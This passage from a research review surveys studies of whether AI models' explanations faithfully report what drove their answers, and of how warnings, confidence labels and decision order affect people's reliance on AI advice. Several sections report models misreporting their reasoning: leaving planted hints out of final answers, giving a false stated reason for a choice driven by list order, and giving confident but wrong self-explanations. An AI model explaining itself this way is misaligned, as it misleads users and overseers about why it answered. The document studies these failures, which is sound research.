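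Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Young's sixth hint, which only reordered the options so that a particular wrong answer came first, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. The models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 attempts, or about 3%. If they switch to any given wrong answer that often by chance, the hint didn't cause about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table, so their traces had no influence to acknowledge. Leaving those switches out would raise the rate in that row from 36% to about 50%.

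Whether users learn of the hint also depends on whether they see the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split across 10,506 switched answers. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so, so someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint about a third of the time.

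Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress in their answers what their traces acknowledge. The prompt may explain at least part of the gap, because it told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so a brief reply could easily leave the hint out. The effect on the user is the same either way. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even a complete and honest trace would leave some answers unexplained.

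### Tests without planted hints

The hint test works only if hints change a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens less often as models improve, so the test stops producing evidence about the best ones. The models Young tested still switched answers in 20 to 45% of attempts, but they were open models, many of them small, and his hints were unusually explicit.

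Other tests look for what drives a model's answers to ordinary questions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in a question that most affect the answer with the concepts that the explanation mentions. Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same but cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely by task. Levy and colleagues' deletions of single sentences from reasoning traces are a similar test.

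Models also contradict themselves without any tampering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The explanation for each answer may seem fine to someone who sees only one of the questions.

Mayne and colleagues measured counterfactual simulatability, with five AI models in place of human readers. These five predicted how 18 other models would classify cases such as patients who might have heart disease, after the researchers changed one or two facts about each case. To measure how much the explanations helped, the researchers calculated

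gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The gain could not reach 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated the maximum gain at about 78%, and the measured gain was 36%.

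This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but weaker evidence that models can report on their own workings. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and by less for the other four families. So most of the gain came from something another model could supply, presumably a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

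Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, were also so misleading that all five predictors made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although under that principle the car should have stayed on course again.

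### Experiments on the model's own surprises

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described a way to find the causes of odd behaviour in realistic conversations. Their system, CHIVE, works in four stages:

1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out behaviour that seems unexpected.
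3. An AI agent suggests causes and tests each one by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and counting how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One prompt contained a small function, randomNum(max, min), that produces random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only one of 30. The original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

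Karvonen and colleagues rely on the counts, which anyone can repeat, rather than assuming that the agent's explanations are correct. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. They label a claim true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. A good explanation should help someone tell the true claims from the false ones, which are plausible because the agent chose to test them.

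The system also found unfaithful reasoning. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the reason given in its trace was that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only four of 30 responses. The show may well have been a hit, so a reader who checked the stated reason would have found nothing wrong.

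Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none made its predictions better than those it made from the conversation alone. One tool's output often described both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but it included the causal link between them for only three of 479 true claims.

### Training models to know their own causes

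Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, including ones from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations.

The training also helped on questions with planted hints, although it had included none. Some questions asked whether the author of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the hint was the user's own opinion. Others were exam questions with hints such as a professor's view. The models had to say whether they would have answered differently without the hint. The table gives their accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. Guessing would score 50%.

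| | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit verdicts | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit verdicts | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

The experiment gave no sign that the trained models had learned to introspect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They seem to have learned how such models tend to behave. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-explanations, so the question is still open.

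A yes-or-no prediction is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask about, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, listing the causes and the experiments that supported them. This worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer, Qwen3.5-397B improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at citing the hint only when the hint was responsible.

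After training, Qwen3-8B named the hint as a cause almost regardless of whether it had affected the answer. On the Reddit verdicts, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had made the difference and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't, up from 1% of each before training. The usual hint test covers only answers that switched, so it would have shown faithfulness rising from 1% to 84%. A model that named every possible influence would score perfectly on that test, but its explanations wouldn't help readers tell which influences had mattered.

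### Why the trained explanations misled strong predictors

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped other AI models predict the effect of edits. Five predictors, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, read the conversation with or without the explanation. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones' predictions worse.

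Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the style of explanation the models had learned. The models' explanations were confident and specific about which edits would change the behaviour, but they were often wrong. A strong predictor could work out exactly what such an explanation implied, and it replaced its own good predictions with ones based on the explanation.

A simple calculation helps explain why weak predictors gained from the same text. Suppose explanations point to the right prediction 65% of the time. A predictor that is right 55% of the time alone gains ten percentage points by always following them, while one that is right 75% of the time loses ten. The stronger predictor would do best to follow them only when its own judgement is unreliable, but if the text sounds certain throughout, the predictor can't tell from it when to do so.

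The result may make the trained explanations look worse than they are. The conversations were long and messy, and an explanation can name the right cause without showing what a particular edit would do. On cases with a single clear trigger, the models named the trigger more often after training than before. Karvonen and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary because the same AI system produced both the training material and the test.

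Their results seem to contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors benefited from ordinary explanations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues asked about patients and employees described by a fixed list of facts, where a sensible account of the decision is often roughly right. CHIVE is designed to find surprising behaviour, which is where users most need an explanation and where a sensible account is least likely to be right.

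None of these predictors was a person, so the experiment can't show how often human experts make the strong predictors' mistake of giving up a sound judgement because a model describes its reasons in convincing detail.

### Whether readers can tell genuine reasons from invented ones

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. Some responses included the model's ordinary explanation of its suggestion, and others included an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. Participants first rated each response separately, then ranked groups of responses by how much they trusted them.

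In the separate ratings, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Average agreement with the statement "I trust this assistant" was close to 4 out of 5 for both genuine and false explanations. In the rankings, people placed the false explanations significantly lower. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may identify a misleading reply when they can compare it with others, but are poor at it when they see only one reply, as chatbot users normally do.

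It is less clear whether the participants detected unfaithfulness. They could not see which reasons had produced a headline, so they can only have reacted to the text. Some of the false explanations referred to random examples of the user's past writing, and participants said that irrelevant information made them trust a response less. They may only have been ranking poor arguments below good ones, and might have ranked a false explanation above the genuine one if it had made more sense.

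Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. If those explanations were often unfaithful too, people were comparing two kinds of made-up explanation, one made up more carefully than the other. The separate ratings also leave room for doubt. Participants had nothing at stake and trusted nearly everything, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed among the high scores.

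### Checking an answer with reasons that didn't produce it

Readers who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful can still evaluate it as an argument, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend. They doubt that models have access to the process that produces their answers. A model could, for example, set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can weigh that evidence whether or not it influenced the model.

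This reply holds when the reader can check the reasons and they would settle the question if true. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to contradict much of what they recommend. Both positions make sense if the danger lies in what the reader doesn't check. A doctor who looks up every piece of evidence doesn't need the explanation to be faithful, but one who looks up only two pieces out of five is trusting that it includes anything that counted against the diagnosis.

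A reason missing from the explanation can also change how strongly the answer counts as evidence. Suppose a runner tells a model that she thinks her sore shin is only a strain, and the model agrees, citing symptoms that do fit a strain. Suppose also that, without her opinion, the model would say "strain" in 90% of cases where it was one and 30% of cases where it was something worse. Its answer would then raise a 50% chance of a strain to 75%. If her opinion increases those rates to 95% and 70%, the same answer raises the chance only to about 58%. Even if every symptom in the explanation checks out, she will be too sure of the answer unless she realizes that the model was partly repeating her guess.

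## Whether changing how explanations are given can fix the problem

Designers can't yet guarantee that a model's explanation gives its actual reasons, but they can change what people see next to an answer and when they see it. They have tried warnings, confidence labels, counter-arguments and forced pauses, usually to stop people from accepting wrong answers. If a format made people doubt everything, they would reject correct answers too, which would replace overreliance with underreliance. A better format would help people tell correct answers from wrong ones (higher discrimination, d′), not just make them less willing to accept any answer (a higher threshold, c).

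### Warnings, highlights and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three formats in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered alone first, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that much of it was bad. One group read a plain recommendation with a short explanation, and the other three read a changed version:

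- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the AI might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked the words GPT-4o had been least sure of as it wrote.
- **Hidden answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which one it meant.

In the table, advice is helpful if following it would have improved the person's answer, and harmful otherwise. For the jar estimates, people "followed" the advice if they moved more than halfway to the AI's number. Bo and colleagues left out cases where the person already agreed with the AI. The d′ and c values are calculated from their published rates.

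| | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Logic, hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
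| Jars, hidden answer | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

All three formats made people follow harmful advice less often, but mostly by making them follow all advice less often. On the logic questions, highlighting made people follow harmful advice 18 percentage points less often and helpful advice 14 points less often. That is a reasonable tradeoff if the AI is wrong in half of its disagreements with the user. If it were wrong in only one in five, highlighting would reduce sound decisions from 62 to 54 per 100 disagreements.

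Hiding the answer worked worst for the jars. People had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and they ended up following helpful and harmful advice equally often. (The paper gives a p-value of .17 for the drop in helpful advice followed. This may be a misprint, since a smaller drop, under a looser definition of following, has a p-value below .001.)

Highlighting probably failed because it marks uncertainty about which word to use rather than about whether a statement is true. GPT-4o may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities even when it has no uncertainty about the claim, and it can give a high probability to every word in a false sentence. Participants weren't told how the system chose the highlighted words.

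The disclaimer on the logic questions was the only format that significantly improved what Bo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed ÷ share of harmful advice followed

This ratio is flawed because it also rises when people just become more reluctant to follow any advice. Someone with a d′ of 1 who follows 69% of helpful advice and 31% of harmful advice has a ratio of 2.2. If she raises her threshold and follows 50% and 16%, the ratio rises to 3.1, although she is no better at telling helpful advice from harmful. The disclaimer did improve people's ability to tell them apart, since d′ also rose while c hardly changed.

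This effect is odd because the disclaimer was the same under every piece of advice, so it contained no information about which advice was bad. If the effect is real, the disclaimer must have made people read more carefully. That would help with a logic question, where the argument and the passage are both on the page, but not with estimating the number of chickpeas in a jar, where those in the middle are hidden. The effect may not be real, though, because the p-value was .04 and the researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number. They could expect about two results below .05 by chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

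People also didn't recognize when they had decided badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they made the right choice. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, because those who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was harmful.

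### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

A warning that makes everyone stricter helps people who trust the AI too much and harms people who trust it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore tried giving different explanations to the same person at different times. Their participants worked through 30 problems each. Some were graduates answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each problem had the same steps:

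1. The participant chose an answer alone.
2. She saw the AI's answer and a percentage for its confidence, and could change her mind.
3. She learned the right answer.
4. She rated her trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The system didn't have to estimate people's trust because they had just rated it. These ratings predicted what people did next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

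The researchers then had the AI adapt its explanations to the user's last trust rating. If the rating was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer, which reduced underreliance by 13–31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. If the rating was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10–23%.

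In the paper's headline results, supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, and counter-explanations improved accuracy by up to 20%. Both figures cover only the moments when trust was low or high and the person had disagreed with the AI. Counter-explanations helped less across all disagreements.

"Inappropriate reliance" here is the sum of two rates, the share of right answers people rejected and the share of wrong answers they accepted. A fall in the sum means that the explanations did more than trade one error for the other. But it doesn't mean that people got better at spotting mistakes. Consider someone whose d′ is always 1 but whose threshold swings with her trust:

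| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust (c = 1) | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| High trust (c = −1) | 93% | 69% | 76% |
| Pushed back to the middle (c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 62% |

Pushing her in the right direction lowers the sum by 14 points, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a later test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the sum fell by a similar amount, from 83.5% to 68.2%. So the method may work purely by persuading people when they need persuading and putting them off when they don't. That would still be useful, and it would explain why showing the same explanation every time worked less well. In the diagnosis task, always showing supporting explanations even lowered doctors' accuracy.

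When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced overreliance, even without an explanation. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer didn't help. People who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may account for part of the explanation's benefit.

These results come from 20 or 30 people per group. The people with low or high trust may also differ between groups, because the explanations could change trust and one habitual sceptic could account for many of the low-trust cases.

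### What a deployed system would need

An ordinary chatbot doesn't ask for a trust rating after each answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer the ratings from the record of each session, using clues such as how often the AI had been right in the last five problems. Estimates from the best of their five methods correlated at 0.51 with people's actual ratings. None of the methods was good at finding moments of low or high trust. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of such moments a method finds with the share of the moments it flags that are correct, were all 0.5 or lower. The methods also relied on information about which answers had been right, which a chatbot usually doesn't have.

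Even if a system could measure a user's trust perfectly, it would also need a good estimate of its own accuracy on the kind of question she is asking, because high trust is a problem only if the AI isn't accurate enough to justify it. The fixed trust limits of 5 and 8 made some sense for AIs that were right 64% or 71% of the time. If a model were right 98% of the time, a user who rated her trust at 9 would be about right, and regularly arguing against its answers would mostly lead her to reject correct ones.

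*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a method that estimates how likely the person and the AI each are to be right about a particular case, then uses the two estimates to decide what to show the person. Three versions reduced overtrust without causing undertrust, so the trade-off between the two isn't inevitable. But a chatbot that answers questions about anything would have trouble estimating how much each user knows about each subject.

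Letting people ask for the explanations they want did not prevent overreliance in a study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. In the study, 306 people judged loan applications with help from an AI. Some could look up several kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and others could get them through a chat. The chat slightly improved people's understanding and trust, but both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understood something better than they did.

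Adjusting explanations to the user's level of trust also raises an ethical problem. A system that detects when a user is unsure could use the same technique to persuade them to accept a bad answer. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the AI is tracking their trust, but their experiments don't show whether the method would still work once users know this.

### Confidence labels

A system that can't tell what the user is thinking may still be able to report its confidence in each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

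The researchers called a label calibrated if the AI was right and highly confident, or wrong and only slightly confident. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones (high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one), and five had the middle label. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by two points on those with miscalibrated labels.

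Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual way. A forecaster who says "90%" and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but they would call her one wrong forecast miscalibrated. Their calibrated labels always matched whether the answer was right, which requires knowing the answers. So the 20 points show what labels could achieve if they perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, much like the doubts that Poelitz and colleagues added only to wrong moves. Every participant saw both calibrated and miscalibrated labels from the same AI, on different puzzles and in a fixed order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

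High-confidence labels made people more willing to take advice, both when it was right and when it meant giving up a right answer for a wrong one. Low-confidence labels made them less willing in both cases. On an index of how often people refused right advice they needed, low-confidence advice scored 5.96 and high-confidence advice scored 0.53. People reacted to the labels much as people in other experiments reacted to hesitant or certain wording, so the labels helped only to the extent that they showed lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones.

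Users may not reward a developer for getting this right. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated highly confident advice 2.48 for usefulness and slightly confident advice 1.87. Whether the label was correct made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Training a model on such ratings would mostly teach it to sound confident.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People might judge an answer better if they thought about the question first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people do this, which they call cognitive forcing. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.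 The AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

When the AI was wrong, 64% of people picked the same ingredient to remove as the AI did, and cognitive forcing reduced that share to 48%. It also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people without any AI. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

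Over all the meals, however, cognitive forcing made no clear difference. People picked the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which offset much of the gain on the meals it got wrong. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

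The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence for deciding first in particular. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested deciding first by itself in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026). The 298 people who finished their study imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of them. Half the participants saw its prediction straight away, and half had to make their own first. Some in each half also saw an explanation that listed and highlighted the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction.

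Deciding first increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%, with or without explanations. Because there were only two possible answers, we can calculate from the overall accuracy and agreement rates that people accepted about 82% of right predictions and 51% of wrong ones. From that starting point, 58% higher odds would mean accepting roughly ten more of every hundred wrong predictions. Overall agreement with the AI rose only slightly, and the wrong predictions could account for most of the increase. So deciding first seems to have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which is more worrying than if they had just become more willing to accept predictions in general.

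Spillner and colleagues were surprised, since they had expected bored participants to stick with their first choice. They suggest that people who had already put effort into a decision were more open to advice. The errors may also have been harder to see than in the meal experiment. Someone who has noticed rice on a plate will find it strange if the AI doesn't list it. Someone who has predicted from a student's grades that he will graduate has no such proof that the AI is wrong when it predicts he will drop out. If that is the reason, deciding first would help people who can find something the AI missed, but would do little for those who only have a hunch that its prediction is wrong.

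The order also changed how explanations affected reported trust. Among people who decided before seeing the AI's prediction, those given explanations reported more trust than those without (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), but among people who saw the prediction immediately, they reported less (3.09 against 3.25). So findings about explanations and trust from experiments that make people decide first may not apply to ordinary chatbot use. Reported trust was only weakly related to how often people agreed with the AI (correlation 0.25).

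### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can also try to train models to be more open about their uncertainty. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec, and announced a new version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the aims most relevant to trust, which are that models should be honest about their knowledge, actions and uncertainty, help people understand things and make their own choices, and do work that people can rely on.

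The experiments on confidence are directly relevant to making models truthful about uncertainty. Stating a model's average accuracy under every answer could be truthful, but it wouldn't help readers judge a particular answer. For that, the model's confidence has to be lower when it is wrong than when it is right, and its answers have to show the difference.

An explanation must be faithful to be truthful about what the model does. In Young's tests, the explanations from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B were not faithful, because its answers never mentioned the planted hints. That model predates this version of the Spec.

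Researchers can test whether explanations help people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. So far, people's confidence has improved much more than their predictions. The experiments provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's models do reliable work, because researchers usually set in advance how often the AI would be wrong.

These aims can also conflict. Suppose a model's confidence in a correct answer is 60%. If users see that figure, some will reject the answer, as people did with low-confidence advice in the puzzle experiment. If the answer sounds certain, more users will end up with the right answer, but they will have no warning when a similar answer is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. An example like this one would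 be more useful.

### One answer written three ways

Suppose the tenant with the 40-page lease asks whether she can keep a cat, and the model says yes, although clause 23 requires the landlord's written consent. The model could explain its answer with a one-sided argument:

> Yes, you can keep a cat. Your lease allows pets, as most leases of this type do, and a quiet indoor cat is very unlikely to cause problems.

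This would probably make her more willing to accept the answer whether or not clause 23 existed, as similar paragraphs did for people who used Theta. It also gives her little reason to check, because it lowers her doubt without making the lease quicker to read.

A two-sided version would add a reason for doubt:

> Yes, you can probably keep a cat. Your lease allows pets. But some leases limit the kind of animal or require the landlord's consent, and yours might too.

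This version mentions the problem, and a careful tenant might look for it. But a model could write the same about any lease, so the warning would cause as much doubt if the answer were right. The evidence that two-sided arguments help people spot errors is also weak. Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations helped most when people already trusted the AI highly, and helped less when shown every time, so this version might suit a tenant who trusted the answer and was about to get the cat.

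The third version tells her where to look and how sure the model is:

> Yes, you can probably keep a cat. Clause 17 on page 12 allows pets, but clause 23 on page 15 may add a condition. I'm about 60% sure, and you can check both clauses in two minutes.

If she looks, she will either find the condition or learn that there isn't one and that she can get her cat. Checking is now clearly worth the time. With a 40% chance of error, an 80% chance of finding it and the same 300 minutes at stake, a two-minute check saves her 96 minutes on average. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and the experiment with Theta, which used sources, both suggest that easier checking helps people catch errors. The model's pointing to both clauses matters because checking clause 17 alone would only reassure her.

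The evidence for adding the percentage is weaker. Fregosi and colleagues' labels helped a lot when they were accurate, but a real model's often won't be. The closest test of the combination is the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, in which explaining the AI's certainty hardly changed d′. Most of the benefit to the tenant would therefore probably come from the page numbers. But she may not check them, just as most Theta users never clicked on a source. Then she would have only "about 60% sure" to go on, which may put her off the cat even if the answer is right.
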